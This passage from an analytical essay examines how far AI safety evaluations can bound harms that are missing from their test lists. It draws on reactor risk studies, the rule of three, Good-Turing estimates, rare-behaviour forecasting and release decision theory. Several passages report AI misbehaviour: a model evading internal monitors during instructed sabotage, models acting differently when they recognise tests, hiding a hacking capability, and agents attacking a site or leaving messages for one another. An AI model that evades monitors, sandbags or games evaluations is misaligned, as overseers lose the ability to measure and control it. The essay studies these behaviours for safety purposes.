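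The possibility of unlisted harm can't by itself settle whether to stop AI development, because stopping may have unlisted effects too. Stopping can also have known drawbacks. Christiano thinks a long, well-enforced global pause would reduce risk, but he warns that a pause on large training runs in the West alone could drive development into countries with laxer rules.

People who favour a halt can answer that delay is easier to reverse than catastrophe. This argument is serious and may be decisive for some systems. But it depends on how bad the unlisted harms could be and whether anyone could undo them, and we can't judge either just from knowing that the list is incomplete.

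The argument supports only a weaker conclusion, that passing tests for the listed harms cannot by itself show that a system is safe. Anyone who claims that it is safe also needs an argument about the unlisted harms. Without one, a pass should count for less when more of the risk lies outside the tests.

### Whether passes create false assurance

Critics also argue that passing results do damage because people misread them. In the example above, a pass leaves 92 units of expected harm. An official who thinks the tests covered everything will believe that only 2 remain, and may approve a system whose benefits are worth 50. If she had been properly cautious before the test, an accurate result would have led her to a worse decision.

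Many of the same researchers have warned about this. Barnett and Thiergart worry about a false sense of security. Khlaaf objects to terms that AI developers have borrowed loosely from other fields. In cybersecurity, red teaming means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation can detect and respond to it. A buyer who knows only that meaning may think a red-teamed AI model has passed a much harder test than it has.

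Even Christiano, who favours responsible scaling policies, thinks it would be bad if the word "responsible" made people feel safer than they should. CeSIA describes a related problem called safetywashing, in which companies present gains in capability as gains in safety.

These explanations show how false assurance could arise, but not how often it does or how much worse it makes people's decisions. Researchers could study this by giving officials the same facts about a system, telling only some of them that it had passed an evaluation, and comparing their decisions. They could tell a third group about the pass and also give them a list of the harms that the tests left out.

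The flattering update to GPT-4o fits the charge. OpenAI later explained that some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because its standard evaluations and a trial with users looked good. None of those tests covered the fault they were warning about. This is only one case, and it doesn't show that OpenAI would have been more careful if it had run no tests.

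A lack of tests doesn't necessarily make a company cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a developer that would prefer not to find out whether its model is useful for hacking. If it found that the model was, and had no way to prevent that use, it would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a model people could use for attacks. False assurance is a good reason to report passing results more carefully, for instance by publishing the assumptions behind them. It would be a reason to abandon testing only if people made better decisions without the results, and the available evidence doesn't show that.

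### The reactor safety study

Nuclear regulators faced both an incomplete list of possible harms and a reassuring summary in the 1970s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), known as WASH-1400, was an ambitious attempt to calculate the risk of accidents at American nuclear power plants. Its analysts drew event trees, which start from a fault such as a broken pipe and branch towards success or failure. They calculated the odds at each branch using fault trees, which give the chances that safety equipment will work, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*.

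The study put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its executive summary compared reactor accidents with dangers such as air crashes, dam failures and meteorites, which made reactors look very safe. But an accident missing from the trees added nothing to the total, however dangerous it was.

The Commission asked a panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, accepted that no set of trees could be mathematically complete. They thought it more useful to ask how close the analysts had come to completeness, and whether the analysts could show with reasonable assurance that the missing accidents added only a little to the risk. The panel couldn't tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but was certain that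 the study had understated its uncertainty. It also found that the executive summary described the study poorly and had lent itself to misuse.

The panel still wanted the Commission to use the method more, for example in deciding which safety problems deserved attention first.

In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the study's overall risk figure as reliable. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. WASH-1400 had identified small losses of coolant and human error as important sources of risk, so its list had pointed towards this kind of accident even though the list was incomplete and the overall figure unreliable.

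Use of the method then grew. According to a later Nuclear Regulatory Commission document, the industry carried out new risk assessments for the Indian Point, Limerick and Zion plants after the Commission raised questions about accidents near large populations. The Commission was also considering a programme to require assessments at many more plants. By the time of *A Review of NRC Staff Uses of Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (1994), the Commission's staff were using the method as an important part of licensing and regulation, although an advisory committee had complained that they used it inconsistently.

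The precedent is encouraging, but reactors are easier to analyse than general-purpose AI. The worst reactor accidents involve damage to the fuel, so analysts can work backwards from that event, but a language model has no single equivalent. Reactors also have layers of protection such as emergency cooling and containment buildings. AI developers have fewer such layers, so they have a greater need to meet the Lewis panel's standard and show that the risk missing from their lists is small. To do that, they would need a way to estimate how much risk their tests have missed.

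## How much undiscovered risk can be estimated from tests

Testers can estimate some of the risk they have missed. The calculations are short, but each covers only part of that risk, and AI testing often violates their assumptions. Suppose a company holds 10,000 test conversations with a chatbot before releasing it to people who will hold 10 million conversations with it every day.

### When every test comes back clean

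If none of the 10,000 conversations goes wrong, the model may never fail, or it may fail rarely and the testers happened not to see it. If it fails in a fraction p of conversations, and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% at a value of p very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. With any failure rate above 3/n, the testers would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

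If 10,000 test conversations produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. At 10 million conversations a day, that result is still compatible with 3,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, since the bound is not a best guess.

Kaur (2026), who works at the research lab of the security company APIsec, applies the rule to public safety benchmarks in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. AdvBench, for example, has 520 prompts, so a clean result gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, or about one in 174. Kaur also calculates how often a model with a given failure rate would get a clean result by luck.

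| True failure rate | 520 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

These figures partly support the use of benchmarks. A test of 520 prompts will almost always catch a harm that occurs once in 100 attempts. But if the harm occurs once in 10,000 attempts, testers should expect a clean result whether or not the model has the fault.

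Testing would take impractically long to verify the low failure rates required in aviation. By the rule of three, engineers would have to run a system for 3 billion hours without a failure to show that it fails no more than once in a billion hours. That is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running at once.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this case in a 1993 paper on life-critical software. They also rejected the shortcut of having separate teams write several versions of a program and multiplying the versions' small failure probabilities together. The multiplication is valid only if the versions fail independently, and showing that they do would take as much testing as the shortcut was meant to avoid.

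Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year by considering what a long run without failures should lead a tester to believe. A tester who began with almost no idea of the failure rate, and has seen the software run for t hours without failing, should give it only about an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that has completed 10,000 test conversations without a failure has about an even chance of getting through its next 10,000. A chatbot that handles 10 million conversations a day would reach that number in less than a minute and a half. Good evidence about how engineers built the system could justify more confidence, but a tester would need a great deal of such evidence to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

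Even these modest bounds assume that the trials are independent, and test prompts often aren't. Benchmark writers tend to reword a limited number of templates, and a model that handles one wording well will probably handle the others well. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ measures how closely their results agree. If the company built its 10,000 conversations from 400 templates with 25 versions of each, and ρ was only 0.1, the test would be equivalent to about 2,900 independent conversations. The upper bound would then rise from 0.03% to about 0.1%. The correction is approximate, but leaving it out makes the upper bound too low.

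Published reports don't always include the data needed for this correction. Anthropic's report on its model Claude 2 stated that four of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But the company sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

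Skilled red teamers can learn more from fewer attempts, as long as they count the attempts properly. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial, not 100. That trial can still provide strong evidence. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a red-team campaign succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. With a fixed benchmark, testers would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to get equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000.

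Testers still have to measure the 90% and the 10%. They can estimate the first by running the campaign against a model known to have the dangerous ability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result. The second is harder to estimate because it requires a model known to be acceptable.

### Types of failure seen only once

The rule of three doesn't apply once tests have found failures, as they usually do, but testers can still estimate how likely they are to see a new kind of failure. Suppose they sort the 10,000 conversations into types, with one type for each kind of failure and one for conversations in which nothing went wrong. If 25 kinds of failure came up exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next conversation will be of a new type, which statisticians call the missing mass, is 25/10,000, or 0.25%. At 10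 million conversations a day, that would mean about 25,000 a day with a kind of failure that the testers had never seen.

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War. The Germans picked three-letter sequences from a book as part of each message's key, and Turing wanted to know how likely the next message was to use a sequence the British had already seen. *When To Stop Fuzzing*, a chapter of the online software-testing textbook The Fuzzing Book, simulates a simplified version of the problem. After 2,000 messages, 802 sequences had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next message would use an unseen sequence was 802/2,000, or 40.1%. Of the next 1,000 simulated messages, 41.2% used a sequence not seen in the first 2,000.

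Testers can estimate how often unseen types of failure occur from the number of types they have seen exactly once, without knowing how many types exist or how common each one is. *Forking* (2026), a paper on language-model training, sets out the algebra. If a type of failure occurs with probability p, the chance that it is absent from the first n conversations and then appears in the next one is p(1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that it appears exactly once in n + 1 conversations is n + 1 times as large, because its single appearance could come in any of them. Adding up over all the types shows that the expected missing mass (the total probability of the types not yet seen) after n conversations equals the expected number of types seen exactly once in n + 1 conversations, divided by n + 1.

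The equation holds on average, and a particular estimate can be wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a guarantee that they credit to a 2003 paper by McAllester and Ortiz. With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate from N samples differs from the true missing mass by no more than

1/N + 2.42 · √(ln(4/γ)/N).

For N = 10,000 and γ = 0.05, this margin is about 5 percentage points. From their estimate of 0.25%, the testers can therefore conclude only that the true figure is below about 5.3%. They would need about 26 million conversations to reduce the margin to 0.1 percentage points.

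The guarantee is pessimistic because it has to hold however common or rare the types are. In the codebreaking simulation, it would have allowed an error of 11 percentage points, but the estimate was only about one point from the measured figure. So 0.25% is probably much closer to the truth than the guarantee implies. But a company worried about a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would need more assurance than that, because an error of even a tenth of a percentage point is a hundred times the rate it cares about.

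The missing mass is also different from the number of missing types. A figure of 0.25% could come from one fairly common failure that the testers were unlucky to miss, or from thousands of very rare ones. To estimate the number of unseen types, the statistician Anne Chao devised a formula that squares the number of types seen once and divides the result by twice the number seen twice. If the testers saw 25 types once and 10 types twice, they would estimate that about 31 more were unseen. In a trial described in the same textbook chapter, this method predicted a total of 65.5 behaviours in a piece of software when testing had found 61. After twice as many tests, the count was 67, so the prediction was close but already too low.

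Kalai and colleagues use the Good-Turing estimator to explain why language models make up facts. If 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. The result applies to facts that nobody could work out from a pattern. *Forking* uses the same estimator to predict how often a familiar stretch of text will continue in a way that the training data did not contain. Both papers estimate gaps in a model's training data. The closest precedent for estimating failures that testers have missed is in software testing.

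### Residual risk in software testing

Software testers often look for security flaws by fuzzing, feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for errors. After months of fuzzing without finding a flaw, they want to know the residual risk, which in this field means the probability that the next input will reveal one. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) points out that ecologists face the same problem when they catch insects in a rainforest and want to know how many species they have missed. It treats each input as an insect and each path that an input takes through the program as a species.

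This approach lets testers use the Good-Turing estimate even if nothing has gone wrong, because they also count harmless behaviours. The first input to expose a flaw would be a new kind of event, so the probability of a flaw can't exceed the probability of something new. Suppose the chatbot's testers sorted all 10,000 clean conversations by topic and style of answer and found that 200 types appeared only once. They would estimate a 2% chance that the next conversation would be of a new type.

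If the testers would have recognised any failure that occurred, the rule of three gives a much tighter bound of 0.03%. The 2% figure, however, shows whether testing is still revealing new behaviour. If it is, the testers have a reason to continue even though they have found no failures.

Böhme tested this and related estimates by fuzzing six security-critical programs for a combined 8.2 months. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the number of inputs grew. This is encouraging because the fuzzer he used, AFL, chooses new inputs partly based on what earlier ones revealed, which violates the assumption that samples are independent. Red teamers do this too when they follow up a promising line of questions. But six programs and one fuzzer are too little evidence to know how accurate the estimates would be for people attacking a chatbot.

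*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) found that the usual form of the estimate also substantially overestimates residual risk, partly because one input can run many pieces of code at once. In the paper's example, the first run of an imaginary program visits 23 pieces of code, each for the first time, so the formula gives a probability of 23, even though a probability can't exceed 1. After 99 runs, the estimate has settled to 0.04. The 100th run enters a rarely used part of the program and visits about a thousand new pieces of code, which raises the estimate to more than 10.

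They corrected this by counting the runs that contain something seen only once, rather than counting the things themselves. In the example, three of the 100 runs do, so the new estimate is 0.03. On real programs, its median error was one-fifth of the older method's. A tester who stopped once the estimate fell below a chosen level would waste about seven times as long with the older method, though its bias is at least cautious because it overestimates the remaining risk. The correction would matter for AI agents, since a single long task can contain dozens of unusual actions that all result from one mistake. Counting each action separately would exaggerate how much remains to be found.

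In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extend the idea from unseen situations to those that are rare in a machine-learning system's data. They measure the share of real use that falls in situations with fewer than some minimum number of examples in that data. With a minimum of five examples, the share was about 95% both for motion data from wearable sensors and for a set of 275 hospital admissions. They take the match as a sign that gaps of this size are a general problem in machine learning.

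The evidence for that is weak, because the result depends heavily on how finely the researchers divide up the situations. In one dataset, they sorted the recordings into 14 physical activities, then subdivided these by sensor tilt and movement intensity into 78 categories. The share of recordings in poorly covered situations rose, although the data hadn't changed. Another dataset had only 275 admissions, so it is unsurprising that most of its detailed diagnosis codes had fewer than five patients.

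The calculation also departs from the Good-Turing method that the paper describes. Pal and colleagues set the probability of each situation equal to its share of the sample, so any situation absent from the sample gets a probability of zero. If they had set the minimum at one example, to measure entirely unseen situations, the answer would always have been zero. Their figures are useful for showing how thinly the data cover known situations, but they don't estimate the probability of situations missing from the data.

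### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so one refusal to help with a poison doesn't mean it would refuse the same request a million times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this variation to measure each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query will produce the unwanted behaviour. This gives much more information than a count of 1,000 refusals, because the refused queries can differ widely in how likely they were to produce the behaviour.

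They found that the riskiest query's chance of producing the behaviour grows in a regular way as the number of queries increases. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 1 in 10⁸ chance, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁶ chance. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it falls by another quarter with every tenfold increase in queries, it will be 4.5 at 10,000 queries and about 3.4 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would then produce the behaviour about once in 2,400 attempts, compared with once in a million for the riskiest of the original 1,000.

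The method uses the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set. The researchers convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and plot each score against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. They fit a straight line through the ten points and extend it to larger numbers of queries. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, and the method assumes the one called the Gumbel distribution.

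Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on queries asking how to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries about each substance, made forecasts from small samples, and compared them with the results from larger samples. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings in which they forecast the single riskiest query, 72% of the forecasts were that close.

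A factor of ten is a generous margin, and some forecasts missed by much more. The average error across those settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the same forecasts were off by less than a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of these errors were between one tiny probability and another, so they may not matter much in practice. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler baseline method. This advantage is important because a forecast that is too low could persuade a developer to release a dangerous model.

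Most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, because that takes little computation. In a smaller experiment that was closer to real misuse, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each query and checked whether they contained a key piece of dangerous information. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. The forecasts were also right 75% of the time about whether at least one query would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

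The method can also warn developers when no single query looks alarming. If users send 100,000 queries and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one produces it is about 63%. A tester who looked only for a reliable way to break the model would miss this risk.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. Developers would want to forecast from thousands of test queries to the billions that deployed models receive each day. The researchers expect the method to extend that far, but this is hard to check because a test set of billions of queries is too expensive to build. They also had to name each behaviour before measuring it, so the method estimates how often a listed harm will occur at scale but provides no information about unlisted ones.

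### What the numbers leave out

All these calculations assume that the test conversations resemble the ones people will have with the system. Kaur compared two safety benchmarks with 9,089 queries from real users. The benchmark prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the users' queries, so a clean result on these benchmarks is poor evidence about ordinary use. The comparison doesn't show whether the benchmarks imitate real attacks well, because most of the users were not attackers.

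However many trials are run, the resulting bound applies only to the kind of queries tested. If the pharmacy chatbot correctly answered all 500 of the testers' English questions about doses, they could claim an upper bound of 0.6% on its rate of wrong answers to such questions. Asking 5 million more in English would still give them no bound for customers who write in Spanish. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same source, and they point out that attackers may change their queries in response to the model.

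Testers also need a rule for sorting failures, and they need to fix it before they see the results. Suppose the 25 failure types that appeared once were all bad advice about a drug, with a different drug each time. If the testers count each drug as a separate type, the Good-Turing estimate is 0.25%. If they count them all as "bad advice about drugs", there is one type, seen 25 times, and the estimate drops to zero. A company that wants a low figure can get one by using broad categories. (Capture-recapture, a related method that compares what two separate searches found, also requires people to decide when two finds are the same.)

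The rule of three assumes that graders recognise every failure, and this assumption causes the most trouble when the risk list is incomplete. If the people or programs grading the conversations detect only half of the failures, the rule limits only the failures they would detect, and the bound on all failures doubles from 3/n to 6/n. If they detect one in ten, the bound is 30/n. If they wouldn't recognise a harm at all, there is no bound on it, however many conversations they grade. For example, graders who don't treat flattery as a fault will count every flattering conversation as clean.

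Software testers have an easier job here than AI evaluators, because automatic tools can detect many kinds of memory error. Even so, Böhme claims a statistical guarantee only for vulnerabilities that the tools can detect. Many chatbot harms, such as a user's growing dependence on the chatbot, may not be visible in any single conversation.

None of the calculations accounts for severity either. The 3,000 daily failures that the rule of three allows could be spelling mistakes or instructions for making a nerve agent. Pal and colleagues propose a version of their measure that weights each situation's probability by its seriousness. In their example from wearable sensors, a fall gets a weight of 1 and ordinary walking gets 0.2. Weighting makes sense for situations on the list, but nobody can assign a weight to a failure that nobody has seen, so a missing mass of 0.25% could be a nuisance or serious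 enough to cancel the release.

### When the argument behind a number is wrong

When an expert calculates the probability of a catastrophe, the result is conditional on the argument behind it being sound. The theory may be false, the model may misrepresent the problem, or someone may have made an arithmetical mistake. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) examines this problem for catastrophes that experts consider extremely unlikely, using the safety of the Large Hadron Collider as a test case.

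If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

Suppose an expert calculates a risk of one in a million using an argument that has a 99% chance of being sound, and that the risk is one in a thousand if the argument is unsound. The sound case adds 0.99 × 10⁻⁶, or about 10⁻⁶, to the total risk, and the unsound case adds 0.01 × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁵. The total is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, eleven times the expert's figure, and about 90% of it comes from the 1% chance that the argument is unsound.

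The effect is strongest when the stated probability is extremely small. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a paper on how courts should treat risky experiments, mentions a speaker at an Oxford conference who referred to probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of an error in the reasoning would be far larger than that. Such a figure is therefore misleading about how sure anyone can be, even if the calculation is correct.

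The formula's weak point is P(X|not A), because someone who doesn't know how an argument might fail can hardly estimate how large the risk would be if it did. In the example, lowering that figure from one in a thousand to one in 100,000 would reduce the total to about 1.1 in a million, close to the expert's original answer. An unsound argument can also overstate a risk, so the formula doesn't show that every small estimate is too low. But a small estimate does need a separate argument for why the risk would stay small if the original argument failed. Engineers partly deal with such errors by adding safety margins.

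The same reasoning applies to test results. Suppose testers estimate that a chatbot fails dangerously in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, but there is a 5% chance that real users differ so much from the test that the true rate is 1 in 1,000. The overall estimate is then about 6 in 100,000. If more testing of the same kind cut the testers' estimate to 1 in a million, the overall estimate would fall only to about 5 in 100,000, because the new tests would still assume that real users resemble the test. If the testers instead studied how people use the chatbot and reduced the 5% chance to 2.5%, the overall estimate would fall to about 3.5 in 100,000.

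## What an incomplete evaluation still settles about a decision

Estimates of undiscovered risk can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, but a developer may not need an accurate one to decide whether to release its model. If release would be a mistake even if there were no undiscovered risk, the size of that risk doesn't matter. Otherwise, the developer only has to know whether the risk is above or below some limit, and the results of tests for listed harms can change that limit.

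### What a fail and a pass can settle

Suppose testers find that a chatbot gives working instructions for a nerve agent to anyone who asks. The developer has enough reason not to release it in that condition, even if little is known about its other faults. If the testers try hard and get no such instructions, they have removed one reason for holding the chatbot back, but every other reason remains, including any that nobody has thought of. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about software around 1970, when he wrote that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none.

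A fail is this decisive only if the harm is large compared with the benefits of release and the result is correct. Testers can make mistakes. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on a set of health evaluations nearly three weeks after launch because it had set up the earlier runs wrongly, according to the change log in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

A fail also counts against a particular option, meaning a model with specific safeguards and users. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was also harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told it to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's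 internal monitors.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 anyway, with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions and monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers let it use tools. In effect, the findings ruled out releasing Astra with the old safeguards but not with new ones. It is harder to say whether the new safeguards are good enough, because one of them is monitoring, which Astra can sometimes evade. OpenAI replies that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it instructed Astra to evade monitors, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security restrictions.

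### A release decision with an unknown term

An invented example shows how much a test can settle when nobody knows the unlisted risk. A developer can release a model to everyone, release it to a small group of vetted customers, or hold it back. The expected loss from unlisted harms if everyone gets the model is u.

| Option | Benefit | Cost if the listed harm occurs | Expected unlisted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
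| Full release | 10 | 50 | u |
| Limited release | 4 | 10 | 0.2u |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the listed harm has probability p, full release is worth 10 − 50p − u and limited release is worth 4 − 10p − 0.2u. Full release is therefore better than limited release when u is below 7.5 − 50p, and limited release is better than holding back when u is below 20 − 50p.

Before testing, the developer puts p at 10%. A pass would lower it to 2% and a fail would raise it to 50%. (These figures fit together if the developer expects a pass five times out of six.)

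| Best option | Before the test | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | u below 2.5 | u below 6.5 | never |
| Limited release | u from 2.5 to 15 | u from 6.5 to 19 | never |
| Hold back | u above 15 | u above 19 | always |

After a fail, full release is worth −15 and limited release −1, before subtracting anything for unlisted harm. The developer doesn't need to settle the value of u, because any unlisted harm would only lower the value of release further.

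A pass can settle a disagreement about release even when people still disagree about u. Suppose one manager thinks u is 1 and another thinks it is 5. Before the test, the first wants a full release and the second wants a limited one. After a pass, both want a full release, though neither has changed their mind about unlisted harm. A third manager who puts u at 30 would hold the model back whatever the result. Her view is close to the futility argument, and to Barnett and Thiergart's rule that development should halt when nobody can justify the assumptions behind the tests.

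The example also shows how much the test is worth. If u is 4, a developer with no test should choose a limited release, worth 2.2. A developer who runs the test can release fully after a pass, worth 5, and hold back after a fail, worth 0. That averages about 4.2, so the test is worth about 2 units. If u is 10, the test is worth half a unit. If u is above 19, it is worth nothing, because no result would change the decision.

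The choice between options depends heavily on some of the numbers in the first table. There, limited release cuts the unlisted loss to a fifth, which is plausible for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice, but much less plausible for a harm that a single customer or runaway agent could cause. If limiting the release removed only a fifth of the unlisted loss, leaving 0.8u, limited release would never be the best option here.

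It is also doubtful that holding a model back causes zero unlisted loss. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so a model can do unlisted harm without being released. Holding a model back may also deprive people of benefits that nobody listed, in which case u could be negative. So a failed evaluation rules out release, whatever the size of u, only if release causes at least as much net unlisted loss as holding back. That seems a safe assumption for most models, but a company that expects a rival to release something worse may dispute it.

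### When a result also changes the estimate of unlisted harm

So far the test has changed p but not u. But listed and unlisted harms can share causes, so a result may be evidence about both. Suppose the developer puts u at 8 before the test and would lower it to 6 after a pass. A pass would then make full release the best option, because 6 is below the limit of 6.5. If u stayed at 8, limited release would be best.

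If a pass lowers the developer's estimate of unlisted harm, u, a fail has to raise it, because the two possible new estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the old one. With five passes expected for every fail, a drop in u from 8 to 6 after a pass requires a rise to 18 after a fail. A company that would treat a fail as an isolated bug and leave u at 8 therefore can't justify lowering u after a pass. It would be worth asking companies before a test what they would conclude from a fail.

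Experiments can partly show how far a pass carries over to things the testers didn't try. OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks written by automated attackers, then tested it on a fixed set of prompts, half of which came from an attacker kept out of training. OpenAI reports high refusal rates on these prompts and better results than earlier models against a separate set of attackers that adapt over several messages. It calls the second result "promising evidence of robustness generalization", which seems fair. But the fixed tests covered biological, violent and cyber harms, all of which were on the list. These tests provide evidence about new routes to listed harms, which might justify lowering part of u, but much less evidence about new types of harm.

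A developer learns almost nothing when a model passes a test that safe and unsafe models all pass. OpenAI stopped using two of its tests for prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the model reads, because recent models had saturated them.

A developer may have reason to raise u even when a model passes. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would elsewhere. Suppose the developer in the example sees signs of this, so a pass lowers p only to 6% and u rises from 4 to 5. This puts u above the new limit for full release, 4.5, so limited release is the best option. With an ordinary pass and u at 4, full release would have been best. Six days after launching Astra, OpenAI revised its system card to say that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and told readers to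 weigh that absence alongside evidence that the model recognises tests.

### Possibilities that nobody has considered

The rule that estimates must average out assumes that the developer has given some probability to everything that might happen. But sometimes a test reveals a possibility she had never considered. Standard Bayesian theory describes how to revise existing probabilities as evidence comes in, so it doesn't cover a possibility that had no probability to revise.

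One remedy is to reserve some probability for possibilities nobody has thought of. The physicist and philosopher Abner Shimony discussed this "catch-all hypothesis", the claim that all seriously proposed hypotheses are false, in his 1970 essay *Scientific Inference*. When someone proposes a new hypothesis, its probability comes out of the catch-all's.

Suppose a model fails every task in a test of hacking ability. Testers think there is a 50% chance that it lacks the ability and a 20% chance that it is hiding it, and they leave 30% for explanations they haven't thought of. They then give the model extra training on similar tasks, and it still fails. They estimate that a model that lacks the ability would still fail 90% of the time, and one that is hiding it would still fail 30% of the time. The odds that the model lacks the ability rather than hiding it therefore rise from 2.5:1 to 7.5:1,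 and the 30% left for other explanations doesn't affect these odds.

The probability itself depends heavily on how likely the second failure was under the unknown explanations. The chance that the model lacks the ability is now 88% if no unknown explanation could have produced that failure, and 56% if every one of them would certainly have produced it. So without knowing anything about what the catch-all contains, the testers can conclude that the chance is at least 56%, but they can't justify claiming much more.

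The philosopher Wesley Salmon thought it hopeless to ask how probable a piece of evidence is under the catch-all, because answering would require predicting the future of science. Working with the two extremes avoids this problem, but it gives a wide range and doesn't justify the original 30%.

John Earman raised another difficulty in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992). If each new theory has to take its probability from the catch-all, less and less is left for later theories. A risk list kept this way would leave a developer who had just found ten surprising hazards with less probability for an eleventh, even though ten surprises are a good reason to expect more. She needs to be able to raise the catch-all's probability as well as lower it.

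*"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013), by the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø, sets out conditions for consistent choice by a person who discovers new actions or consequences. Anyone who meets these conditions must keep the relative probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged. The old probabilities scale down when new possibilities appear, which is the reverse of ordinary Bayesian learning, where some possibilities are removed and the rest scale up.

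For example, the makers of a pharmacy chatbot might expect a serious dosing error with a probability of 6%, a serious data leak with 3%, and neither with 91%. For simplicity, assume that only one of these can happen. The makers then realise that the chatbot might help a customer plan an overdose, and they assign this a probability of 10%. The old figures each shrink by a tenth, to 5.4%, 2.7% and 81.9%, so a dosing error is still twice as likely as a leak.

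The result lets a developer keep her ranking of the old risks when she discovers a new one. But the developer supplied the 10% herself, and the theory gives no basis for choosing it over 1% or 40%.

The 2013 theory also describes people who don't expect surprises. In a 2017 paper on "awareness of unawareness", Karni and Vierø extended it to people who do. They showed that, under further conditions, one can infer from a person's choices how likely she thinks she is to discover an unknown consequence, and how good or bad she expects it to be. So something like u can be a legitimate part of a decision. But the conditions only require choices to be consistent, and a reckless company can meet them as well as a cautious one.

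Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson think the proportions should sometimes change. In one of their examples, you see your partner entering your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late, and you suspect an affair. Someone then suggests that the two of them may be planning your surprise party, which hadn't occurred to you. An affair should now seem less likely, relative to their simply being friends, than it did before.

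A defender of the rule can answer that it applies to what you believed before you saw your partner at the door. You keep those proportions, add the party as a possibility, and then update on what you saw, which friendship now explains much better. I find this reply convincing in the affair example, but a company with years of test results would struggle to reconstruct what it would have believed without them.

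Similar cases come up in AI testing. A developer who learns that her agents leave messages for each other should consider an escape from the test environment more likely, relative to a wrong drug dose, than she did before. Reducing both probabilities by the same proportion would ignore what she learnt.

In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Steele and Stefánsson ask how people can prepare for surprises that, by definition, they can't describe. Part of their answer is that people learn to recognise the situations in which surprises are likely. A developer doesn't need to know what the surprises will be to expect fewer of them from a small change to a model that millions of people have used for a year than from connecting a thousand copies of a new model.

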